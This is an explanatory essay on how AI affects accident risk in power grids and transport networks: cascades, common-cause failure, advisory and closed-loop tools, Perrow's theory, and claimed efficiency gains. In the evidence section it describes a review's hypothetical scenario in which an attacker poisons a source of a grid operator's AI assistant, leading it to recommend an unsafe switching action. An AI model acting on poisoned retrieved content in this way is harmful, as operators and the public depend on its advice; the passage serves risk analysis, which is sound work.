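# AI in critical infrastructure: larger accidents, efficiency gains and systemic risk

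## How power and transport networks fail, and what AI does in them

Critical infrastructure consists of networks whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, transport, water and communications. Much of it has long run automatically. Railway signals, and the relays that cut off a faulty power line, follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI), a newer addition, is software that derives its rules from data. Network operators now use it to forecast demand, find failing equipment and advise control-room staff, and in some places it controls equipment directly.

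People disagree about how AI affects the safety of power and transport networks. Some argue that it makes far larger accidents possible, because the same system, supplier or rule ends up affecting many places at once. Others answer that AI makes these networks cheaper and safer, or that ordinary engineering and regulation can keep accidents small. To judge these arguments, we need to know how networks without AI fail and how much authority AI has over networks today. This section begins with the power grid because most other networks stop working soon after it does.

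### How a power grid works

Wires store no electricity, and batteries still hold only a small part of what a country uses in a day, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers consume, second by second. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether they do. The large generators across a grid spin in step, at a speed that gives 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; it rises when there is too much supply. A deviation of a few per cent is enough to make power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which deepens any shortage.

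Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure at a given place, also has to stay within limits. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), gives 5% above or below the nominal value as an example. Engineers call a grid stable if it can hold both quantities steady through a sudden change, such as the loss of a large generator. Instability can lead to cascading failures and widespread blackouts, according to *AI for the Grid*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

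Operators in control rooms prevent this by directing power stations to raise or lower output and ordering lines in or out of service. According to Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, about 140 primary and backup control centres serve the high-voltage transmission network in the United States, processing data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

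Grid operators' main safeguard is the N-1 rule, which says that a grid with N large elements must be able to keep working if it loses any one of them. Control-room software simulates the loss of each major line, transformer and generator in turn, repeatedly throughout the day. If a simulated loss would overload other equipment, operators adjust the power flows in advance. After a real loss, they usually have about half an hour to get the grid ready to survive another.

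The capacity that this leaves unused is a safety margin, which costs money every hour but is needed on only a few bad days. In North America, that margin may be getting thinner in practice. A June 2026 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, found that the grid performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks are reducing the margin for error, the American Public Power Association reported.

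### A cascade on three lines

Suppose three identical lines run from a group of power stations to a city. Each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW), and current divides equally among them. If one fails, perhaps because a tree has fallen on it, its share moves at once to the other two.

| City's demand | Load on each of three lines | Load on each of two lines after one fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
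| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | Both hold, with 10 MW to spare on each |
| 200 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW | Both hold, with nothing to spare |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | Both are overloaded |

On an ordinary day the three cases look much alike because no line exceeds its limit. They differ only after the fault. At 240 MW, the two remaining lines heat up and sag. After some minutes, one of them goes out, either because it touches a branch or because its relay disconnects it to prevent damage. The last line must then carry all 240 MW, more than twice its rating, so it goes out too and the city loses power. This is called a cascade, in which a failure in one part overloads or disables others, which then disable more.

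A group of n identical lines, each with capacity C, can survive the loss of one line if total flow does not exceed (n − 1) × C. Two lines can therefore run at up to half of their combined capacity, three at up to two thirds, and ten at up to 90%. Real lines differ, and current divides among them according to their electrical properties, so operators need a simulation rather than this formula.

The time available to respond matters as much as margin. In the 240 MW case, an operator who acts while the lines are still heating can cut off 40 MW of demand, bring each line back to 100 MW, and keep supplying the other 200 MW. No person could do this if the lines opened within a second. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when its parts are so closely linked that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Cascades can also spread without overloads. In the 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal,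 rising voltage made one plant after another disconnect.

Failures also cascade through transport networks, usually more slowly than through power grids. A closed motorway pushes traffic on to side roads until they jam. A broken-down train holds up those behind it and leaves crews and carriages in the wrong towns for the next day's timetable. Unlike a power grid, where a shutdown is itself the accident, a single vehicle can usually stay safe by stopping.

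### Failures that do not spread

Now suppose that in the safer case, 180 MW, all three lines have relays of the same make. A software update gives every relay the wrong setting, so that each opens at 50 MW instead of above 100 MW. Each line is carrying 60 MW, so all three disconnect at once and the city loses power, as before.

Here the lines failed at once because they shared a flaw, even though the margin was ample and no line overloaded another. This is called a common-cause failure. The shared cause can also be a supplier, a stream of input data or a setting. Correlated failure is the broader statistical term for failures that coincide more often than they would if the parts failed independently.

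If each line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a billion, or about once in 2.7 million years. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 daily chance that a flaw in the relays disables all three, the city would lose its supply about once in 27 years, and nearly all of the risk would come from the relays. Adding a fourth line with the same relays would make it a thousand times less likely that all the lines fail independently on the same day, but it would not reduce the risk from the relays.

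The N-1 rule protects against cascades that begin with the loss of one element. It protects much less against a common cause that disables several at once, because it assumes that large elements mostly fail one at a time. Planners do study some double losses, such as two lines on the same tower. A common cause can also start a cascade. For example, a shared flaw could disable two lines out of ten, and the resulting overload could then disable the other eight.

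### How to measure an accident

Accident reports usually give the number of people affected, the megawatts of demand lost, the hours until supply returned, and the cost. The joint US-Canadian task force on the blackout of August 2003, the largest in North American history, estimated that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Cost estimates typically vary this widely because, unlike lost demand, which is metered, they depend on assumptions about spoiled goods, idle workers and business that people only postponed.

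The measures can rank accidents differently. A 1,000 MW failure lasting ten hours and a 10,000 MW failure lasting one hour both leave 10,000 megawatt-hours undelivered. At an assumed value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, each costs $100 million. But the longer failure is more likely to spread to other networks, because batteries at mobile-phone masts often run down within hours and hospital generators need refuelling. The shorter one affects ten times as much demand and is more likely to bring down the whole grid. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole network or several networks will fail, rather than one part, so it includes both possibilities.

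Transport failures are measured mainly in deaths and injuries, and also in passenger-hours of delay. In any network, the number of incidents is the least informative measure, because it counts a blackout on one street the same as a blackout across a region.

### Machine learning and language models

In a utility, "AI" can refer to two different kinds of software. The older kind is narrow machine learning, in which a model learns one task from one sort of data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, gives simple examples such as a regression that predicts demand from temperature and time of day, or a decision tree that indicates whether a transformer needs maintenance. The output is a number or a category, which engineers can check against what later happened. Researchers have worked on such methods for decades, according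 to a NERC white paper summarised by the American Public Power Association. Many commercial energy products still rely on them, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), although neural networks are increasingly used for tasks such as local weather forecasting.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply to almost any request. This breadth makes them useful to an operator with a thousand documents to search, but also hard to test, because nobody can list in advance every question they will get. Their characteristic error is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement.

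A different error is misreading an abbreviation. Asked which outages affect "COI", a general chatbot may take the letters to mean a certificate of insurance, when the operator means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission path. Khuhro, an executive at the software firm OATI, gives this example in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering panel. On the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described models that invented data categories and answered in the wrong query language. Anderson recommends giving the model well-ordered grid data and having it call conventional power-flow software for the physics. Some of these faults may become less common with newer models, but the conventional software will probably still be needed because an operator has to be able to check the result.

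Security rules have also slowed the use of language models. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory formerly called NREL, states that NERC's rules for protecting critical systems allow no cloud service, and proposes models that run on the operator's own premises, even on a laptop. That reading may be too strict or out of date, because Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has pointed to working examples of cloud-based control-room software that comply with the rules.

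### Forecasting, planning and maintenance

The risk of an accident depends less on the type of model than on what separates its output from the equipment. Most current uses put a person and a good deal of time between the two. An International Energy Agency survey that CSIS cites found that 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The last figure is oddly low, since load forecasting is one of the industry's oldest uses of machine learning, and it may partly reflect what respondents chose to call AI. The survey also predates some 2026 deployments.

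Maintenance models check sensor readings for signs of wear so that crews can replace parts before they break. In the United States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers, according to a figure the IEA cites from the vendor C3.ai. The New York Power Authority applies AI to drone images to find vegetation that needs cutting back. Chile uses an AI model to predict wind output, and ERCOT has a machine-learning tool that forecasts battery charge levels and the demand of large flexible customers.

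AI is increasingly used to plan the grid. Before a new power station can connect, engineers have to study its effect on the rest of the grid. These studies take 18 to 27 months at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the transmission network in a band of central US states. Stewart and colleagues report that the Pool is developing an AI tool with Hitachi and NVIDIA that it expects to cut the time by up to 80%, and that applicants will still be able to choose the conventional study. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working on connection planning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes how the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds research on faster connection studies and on tools for real-time operation.

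Forecasts can strongly influence how a power grid is run, even though they don't control anything. Operators rely partly on predicted demand to decide how many power stations to keep in reserve for the next day. If the prediction is badly wrong, they may not have the margin they think they have.

Nobody seems to have a full list of the AI systems in use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered every electric, gas and water utility in the state to file an inventory of all its AI systems within 60 days. The order suggests that the regulator didn't already have such a list.

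### Advice to control rooms

The best-documented adviser is in California. The state's grid operator, CAISO, is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, and in that role it reviews requests to take equipment out of service. The industry calls these planned removals "outages", even when no customer loses power. Each one uses up some of the margin that the N-1 rule requires. Two outages that are harmless separately may leave the grid unable to survive a further loss if they fall on the same day, so an error in the paperwork can be serious.

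In 2025 CAISO began piloting Genie, a language-model assistant from OATI, for this work. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in CAISO's own description of the pilot, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory and that operators would keep the final decision. Genie was in production by 2026. According to Khuhro, more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night Genie goes through the next day's 500 or more requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. Another part of the system monitors critical outages continuously and sends alerts.

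These figures measure speed and come from the company that sells the tool. Khuhro gives no figure for how many faulty requests the tool misses. When the panel's audience asked about missed events, the answer was to compare AI results with older methods and to keep a person as a second check. How well that check works depends on whether reviewers still look closely at requests the tool has not flagged.

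Other advisory tools are at earlier stages. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools to help with storms, wildfires and surges in demand in the laboratory's own operations centre. Southern California Edison has a chatbot for the engineers who maintain its communications network, so it is only indirectly involved with the power lines.

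### Closed-loop control

Closed-loop control means that a machine acts on the network without a person approving each action. It is much older than AI. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, and automatic generation control sends power stations small corrections every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. Both follow fixed formulas. Using learned models for closed-loop control is new, and so far it happens mainly at the edges of the grid.

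The largest example by number of devices is in buildings. According to the IEA, AI manages more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, adjusting them to market conditions in real time. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* likens such controllers to cruise control for a building. Together the devices provide 2,000 MW of demand response, meaning consumption that can fall or move to another hour when the grid is short of power. That is about 1.3 kW per device, roughly the draw of a small electric heater, but the total is about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

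Stewart and colleagues describe Entergy Louisiana, a utility that uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failure, as a successful case of closed-loop optimisation. Its system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes by rerouting power and isolating faults automatically. However, part of the benefit comes from crews replacing weak transformers before they fail, which is maintenance rather than automatic control. Utilities have also long had switches that reroute power by fixed rules, and the published totals do not show how much the learned model contributed. Whatever its contribution, the automation controls local distribution lines, where a mistake would probably cut power to some streets.

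None of these deployments puts AI in charge of a high-voltage transmission grid. Researchers have tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator, for frequency control, battery dispatch and line switching. Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained system could push a real grid past its limits, and they describe a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based program checks it. The IEA notes that security obligations on control systems are a further barrier. Operators and conventional software still control which large power stations run and which major lines open.

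### Driverless fleets

AI already has more authority on the roads than on the grid. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu's Apollo Go does the same in China. Software steers and brakes throughout the trip. Remote staff can offer guidance when the software cannot resolve a situation, but they do not, and at city speeds could not, approve each manoeuvre. The techniques behind language models are entering this field too. The IEA mentions vehicles that can infer from a football rolling into the street that a child may follow.

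Driverless vehicles do not necessarily use AI. Automatic metro trains have run since the 1980s on fixed rules and closed tracks, where engineers could foresee nearly every situation. A robotaxi drives among pedestrians and other drivers, and no one could write out all the rules it would need. Its software fully controls each car in the fleet, often with the same version running in many cities, but it does not control the road network, where traffic lights mostly follow timers and sensors. Signallers and interlocking systems keep trains apart, and human controllers still direct aircraft.

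## The case that AI makes much larger accidents possible

If ten cities use the same version of a driving program, a fault in it affects all ten. People who expect AI to make accidents larger apply the same reasoning to power, water and communications. Their argument doesn't require AI to be less reliable than what it replaces. The security analyst Anna Corsaro writes in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* that the main problem is a different kind of failure, which operators find harder to predict and diagnose, rather than more frequent failure.

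### Five premises

Different writers stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Operators in many places come to depend on one AI system or supplier.
2. Any flaw in that system is therefore present in all those places.
3. The system acts faster than people can intervene.
4. Operators use the efficiency it brings to run their networks with less margin.
5. Manual skills and fallbacks decay. (A fallback is the simpler system, procedure or person that takes over when the main system fails.)

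*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) states the first two premises most directly. It describes a "single-model" risk, in which hundreds of applications across critical infrastructure come to depend on one model, making it a single point of failure. It separately discusses different models that fail in the same way, for instance because their developers used similar training data. It also criticises the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This test may miss smaller systems that operators have built deeply into infrastructure. A modest forecasting model could pose systemic risk if every grid operator used it.

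The third premise is that AI can carry out decisions faster than people can monitor, check and approve them. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this the speed-oversight gap in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They contrast it with physical failures that spread over hours and leave operators time to respond. The contrast fits railways better than power grids, where protective relays already act within a fraction of a second. On a grid, AI would mainly speed up decisions that people now make slowly, such as which power stations to run tomorrow.

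To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a grid operator keeps 1,000 MW of generation in reserve because its demand forecasts are sometimes wrong by that much. An AI model halves the usual worst error, so the operator halves the reserve to 500 MW and saves money every day. On a day unlike any in the training data, the forecast is 900 MW too low. The old reserve would have covered the gap, but the new one leaves the operator 400 MW short. Whether operators actually cut their safety margins when AI makes them more efficient is an empirical question.

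The fifth premise is that AI can gradually take over decisions without anyone choosing to let it. Corsaro expects tools that begin by making recommendations to become the real decision-makers as operators get used to them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, also see a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests, though they leave it to employers to prevent this through training and procedures. Cost can have the same effect when companies save money by replacing the workers who could have taken over from the AI. A supplier of waste-sorting robots told Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that some customers just compare the price with their labour costs and buy if the robots pay for themselves within about two years.

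### Ten regions and one controller

Suppose a country has ten regions, each with its own grid controller. Each controller has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of regional failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one per decade.

Suppose ten regions each have their own controller, and each controller fails independently in 1 year out of 100. If one equally reliable controller replaces all ten, the expected number of regional failures stays at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 a year. But the chance that all ten regions fail in the same year rises from 10⁻²⁰ (0.01¹⁰) to 10⁻², because they all fail whenever the shared controller does.

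| Regions that fail in a given year | Probability with ten separate controllers | Probability with one shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| One | 0.091 | 0 |
| Two | 0.004 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 0.0001 | 0 |
| All ten | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |

The shared controller would look safer for a long time. The chance of getting through thirty years without a failure is 74% with the shared controller and 5% with separate ones. A good record over a few decades is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a much larger accident, which is what worries the argument's supporters.

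Even if the average is the same, outages can do more harm when they hit all ten regions at once, because no neighbour can send electricity or repair crews. Hacker and colleagues make this a criterion of systemic risk, which they say can involve collective harm greater than the sum of the individual harms.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because ten real controllers would not be fully independent. A single heatwave or telecommunications failure could disable all of them, and the chance of that is far higher than 10⁻²⁰ a year. If such an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, sharing a controller makes the loss of all ten regions about a hundred times more likely, rather than a billion billion times.

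The regions may also share software only partially, by running separate copies of it. If one failure in ten comes from a flaw that disables every copy at once, the yearly chance of losing all ten regions to such a flaw is about 1 in 1,000.

A supporter of the shared controller could reply that one supplier with ten customers can afford much more testing. If this made the controller ten times as reliable, regional failures would fall by about nine tenths. But even allowing for the outside event, all ten regions would still fail together about ten times as often as they would with separate controllers.

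### Which premises the conclusion needs

The ten-region example depends on the first two premises, and the second does not necessarily follow from the first. Operators may run different versions of a system or train it on local data. A shared flaw would also cause failures everywhere at once only if something triggered it in every region at about the same time. A faulty update that the supplier installs everywhere overnight would meet that condition. A model that misjudges ice storms would probably fail in one region first, and that failure would warn the others.

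Some of the interviews by Schön and colleagues count against the first premise. One expert on waste sorting reported that a model trained at one plant did not work at another nearby. Another expert said their company had given up on building a universal model. If infrastructure is like waste sorting in this respect, operators will need many local models, although these could still come from one supplier and run on the same underlying software.

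The first two premises are also not enough by themselves. If staff in the ten control rooms notice the failure in time and can run the grid without the controller, their work becomes harder but there is no blackout. For a large accident, the argument also needs the third premise, under which people have no time to act, or the fifth, under which they no longer know how. Either is enough. The fourth premise only strengthens the case, because with less margin, people have less time, and a failure in three or four regions is more likely to overload the rest.

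Even without a shared system, fast automatic action and thin margins could let one local mistake cascade into a large accident. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout. They explore such risks through invented scenarios rather than observed failures. Grids have always been at risk of such a cascade, and AI would worsen that risk, whereas the shared controller creates a danger that ten separate controllers largely avoid.

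### Perrow's normal accidents

Much of this reasoning goes back to the American sociologist Charles Perrow. According to his *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), the theory began with a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and that paper led to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, according to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced correct yet misleading instrument readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

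Perrow concluded that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling lets the resulting failures spread. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, but they can be very rare.

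Several features on Perrow's list correspond to the five premises. Complex systems have common-mode connections, in which one component serves several others, and their operators have only indirect information and a limited understanding of what is happening. Tightly coupled systems allow no delay and have little slack and few substitutes for equipment or staff. Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, classifies the power grid as tightly coupled because its supply and demand must always match.

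Perrow also described a dilemma over who should control systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult. But complexity calls for local control, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign. An AI controller that receives data from everywhere and reacts at once would still have to cope with combinations of faults that nobody foresaw and that its training data may not contain.

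The ten-region failure, however, has a single cause, so it is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He would probably have classed it as a component failure, a much more common and preventable type of accident. He applied the distinction strictly and did not count the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers, designers or workers had made serious, avoidable mistakes. *Normal Accidents* therefore supports the premises about speed and margin more than those about shared systems.

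Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) is more relevant to shared systems. According to a summary by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, the book calls for breaking up concentrations of people, corporate power and critical infrastructure, including electricity and computer systems. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, notes that Perrow considered the dominance of Microsoft Windows the key source of the internet's vulnerability. The worry about shared software therefore predates the present wave of AI, and AI makes the problem worse only if it concentrates dependence more than ordinary software already does.

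In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow suggested that the millennium bug, a flaw in how many computers stored dates, could become the quintessential normal accident. The same event, midnight on 31 December 1999, would trigger the flaw in all of them. Programmers spent years on repairs, and only minor failures followed. This suggests that engineers can fix even a widespread flaw if they know what it is and when it will matter. With a flaw in a learned model, they may know neither.

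### Who has applied the theory to AI

Researchers were applying Perrow's ideas to AI by 2018. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI's rapid spread across sectors, often under competitive pressure, could disrupt the arrangements that normally keep technology under control. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, contrasted Perrow's pessimism with research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

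*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues more specifically that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more normal accidents. Centralising such a system reduces its complexity but tightens its coupling, while decentralising it does the opposite. If that is right, splitting one shared controller into ten interacting ones would replace some of the risk of a common-cause failure with a risk of unforeseen interactions.

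Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, applied the theory to "embodied" AI, meaning AI in physical machines such as inspection drones and robots. They argue that AI performs well under uncertainty that statistics can represent, but poorly in cascades and other unexpected events outside its training. Because these systems often work in tightly coupled networks, an AI failure could spread far beyond its origin, especially through electricity and communications, on which other infrastructure depends.

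People who make this case do not oppose AI in infrastructure. They recommend limiting its autonomy and requiring human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure. Although their third premise treats AI's speed as a danger, they would allow full automation for stopping an electrical cascade, because people are too slow to do it, provided that engineers have built in safeguards.

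### How much evidence there is

Thapa and colleagues, whose review appeared in August 2026, give the most systematic account. They divide the risks of advanced general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure into five dimensions:

- new capabilities for attackers and defenders
- ways for attackers to get in through data, models and suppliers
- the spread of failures from one system to others
- the loss of effective human control
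- the capacity of organisations to respond

The review is mainly about security, and its first two dimensions largely concern attacks. The other three also apply to accidents. On the spread of failures, the review covers shared models, cascades between networks, and automation that outpaces people. It also describes a paradox in which AI protection systems amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another, which recalls the safety device that failed at Three Mile Island.

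One of their scenarios shows how the dimensions combine. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant that searches manuals and past incidents. An attacker corrupts one of its sources, so during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator facing too many alarms accepts the recommendation. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the wrong information, which delays recovery. An out-of-date manual could start the same sequence without an attack.

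The scenario is plausible, but it does not describe an actual event. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 deal with new capabilities and only 23 with the spread of failures between systems. Thapa and colleagues say the empirical evidence on such spread is "sparse" because AI-related cascades across sectors are hard to observe and confirm. It could also be sparse because few have happened. They caution that their counts reflect what people have published, not how often failures occur. The review's focus on general-purpose models also limits it, since much of the AI now in power grids is narrow machine learning.

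Schön and colleagues, writing for the German Informatics Society in December 2025, make a broader claim with less evidence. They argue that building AI into infrastructure risks creating fragile systems where a local disruption sets off failures in previously unconnected fields, and that dependence on a few suppliers exposes whole sectors to correlated failures. Their evidence is a literature review that did not follow a systematic protocol, plus six interviews for case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste. They present the interviews as illustrations, and none of the case studies is about running a power grid or a transport network.

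Sharma and Pursiainen's March 2026 paper is conceptual and contains no new data. For the claim about normal accidents, they cite a 2021 article by Victor Galaz and colleagues, which Schön and colleagues also cite for the claim about cascades. Because these works partly draw on the same source, their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Together they establish a plausible mechanism but do not show how likely it is.

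### Widespread does not mean existential

Even a failure in all ten regions would not by itself threaten humanity's survival. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish civilisation-scale disasters from existential ones, which they define as human extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They argue that linking an initial fault to an existential outcome requires separate evidence that the failure spreads, that people cannot stop it, and that they cannot recover afterwards. The five premises concern the first two requirements and barely cover recovery. Recovery can be quick, as in North America in 2003, when power returned within days of a blackout.

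Darius and colleagues skip over this distinction when they write that a blackout could bring a functioning society to a complete halt. Perrow thought catastrophes were very hard to produce, despite his theory's reputation for pessimism, because many conditions have to coincide. The encyclopedia entry cites a US government calculation that the country had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, where thousands died. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other conditions were missing. A blackout could end in permanent collapse only if something stopped engineers from restarting the grid for months or years, long enough for water, food and fuel supplies to fail as well.

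## The case that AI makes infrastructure cheaper and safer

Supporters of AI in infrastructure point to the harm and waste that already occur without it. People crash cars every day, equipment fails because nobody noticed it wearing out, and grid operators pay for generators they rarely need. If AI reduces these losses, refusing to use it allows avoidable ones to continue. The best evidence comes from driverless cars, because researchers can count their crashes. Most of the figures for power grids come from computer models or scenarios for 2035, and only a few from equipment in use.

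### A cold week in Europe

van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, tried out AI applications on PyPSA, a computer model of a power system. They simulated one bitterly cold week in Europe, when the grid strained to keep homes warm. RAND, where they did the work, reports very different results for three applications:

- Load reduction, in which software runs the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently, more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.
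- Load shifting, in which a washing machine might wait until evening, improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand, but had little effect on prices.
- Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

The likely reason is how a grid meets peak demand. The example below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than RAND's model. Suppose a grid can generate 100,000 MW and a cold spell pushes demand to 95,000 MW by day and 88,000 MW by night.

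| | Demand by day | Demand by night | Spare capacity by day | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95,000 MW | 88,000 MW | 5,000 MW | |
| AI cuts all demand by 6% | 89,300 MW | 82,720 MW | 10,700 MW | 6% less |
| AI moves 3,000 MW from day to night | 92,000 MW | 91,000 MW | 8,000 MW | Unchanged |
| AI gets 2% more from wind turbines producing 2,000 MW | 95,000 MW | 88,000 MW | 5,040 MW | Unchanged |

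A 6% cut in demand more than doubles the spare capacity because there was so little to begin with. It also saves more than 6% of the cost of generation, since operators can switch off the most expensive power stations first. Shifting demand to other hours lowers the peak but uses the same amount of energy. In a mild week, it would replace expensive daytime power with cheap power at night. In a cold week, demand is almost as high at night as during the day, so expensive stations run at night too.

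Turbine software can only make better use of the wind that is blowing. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies found that low winds often follow a severe cold wave in the United States because a stable high-pressure system moves in. If the same happened in the simulated week, the software had little wind to use, and it might do better in a windier week.

van Soest and colleagues distinguish between AI on the customer's side of the electricity meter, which helped, and AI on the supply side, for which they found no evidence of a benefit. They add that the second result may reflect the limits of their method. *Identifying high-impact consumers' behavioural changes for flexibility and demand reduction* (2025), a separate model of a net-zero European energy system, also points to the customer's side: it identifies heating as a priority both for steady reductions and for trimming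 peaks.

The 10% saving is for one extreme week, so AI would not necessarily cut a year's costs by 10%. The energy that the software saves inside buildings is also an input to a grid model, so the model can estimate what the grid gains if the software works, but can't test whether it works. The gains from different applications also don't simply add up. Van Soest and colleagues found that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. A separate RAND simulation by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, found that too many AI-equipped operators could make a grid perform worse.

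### What the IEA thinks AI could save

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has made the best-known worldwide estimates. Its *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that using AI to operate and maintain power plants could save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 by cutting fuel use and other costs. AI could also free up to 175,000 MW of capacity on existing transmission lines. A 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That figure includes savings in industry, transport and buildings as well as electricity.

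The agency estimated the 2035 figures for power plants and lines by scaling up results from real case studies of existing AI uses to the whole sector. It allowed for regional differences in digital infrastructure but assumed that the industry would overcome many of the present barriers. The figures are therefore conditional forecasts, and the "up to" attached to them matters. The totals could also be too high because companies tend to publish case studies of successful projects. On the other hand, the agency left out uses that nobody has invented yet.

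Barriers remain. Energy companies in an IEA survey named a lack of digital skills as the largest one, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

Part of the possible saving would come from reducing curtailment, which is when wind and solar farms produce less electricity than they could because the grid has no use for it or cannot carry it. According to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, Britain curtailed about 8.3 million megawatt-hours of wind power in 2024, which cost consumers roughly £400 million. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that one percentage point less curtailment worldwide in 2035 would avoid burning about 28 million tonnes of coal and 14 billion cubic metres of gas. Better forecasts could prevent some curtailment, but when the wires are full, forecasts cannot help much unless operators can also get more power through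 them.

### Rating a power line by the weather

A power line's thermal capacity is the load that brings it to its highest safe temperature, beyond which it would sag too far. Operators have traditionally used a fixed or seasonal limit based on hot weather and little wind. On most days the air cools the line better than this, so it could safely carry more. Dynamic line rating replaces that limit with one based on the actual weather.

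The calculation balances heat gained against heat lost. Electrical heating grows with the square of the current. Cooling is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperature of the line and that of the air. Ignoring sunshine, and assuming the same wind, this gives:

capacity today = fixed rating × √[(maximum line temperature − air temperature today) ÷ (maximum line temperature − air temperature assumed)]

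In the earlier example of a cascade, three 100 MW lines supplied a city, and after one was lost, the other two had to carry 120 MW each. If the lines must stay below 75°C and their fixed rating assumes air at 35°C, that rating is based on a difference of 40 degrees between the line and the air. On a 15°C day the difference is 60 degrees, so each line can carry 100 × √(60/40), or about 122 MW, which is just enough to prevent the cascade.

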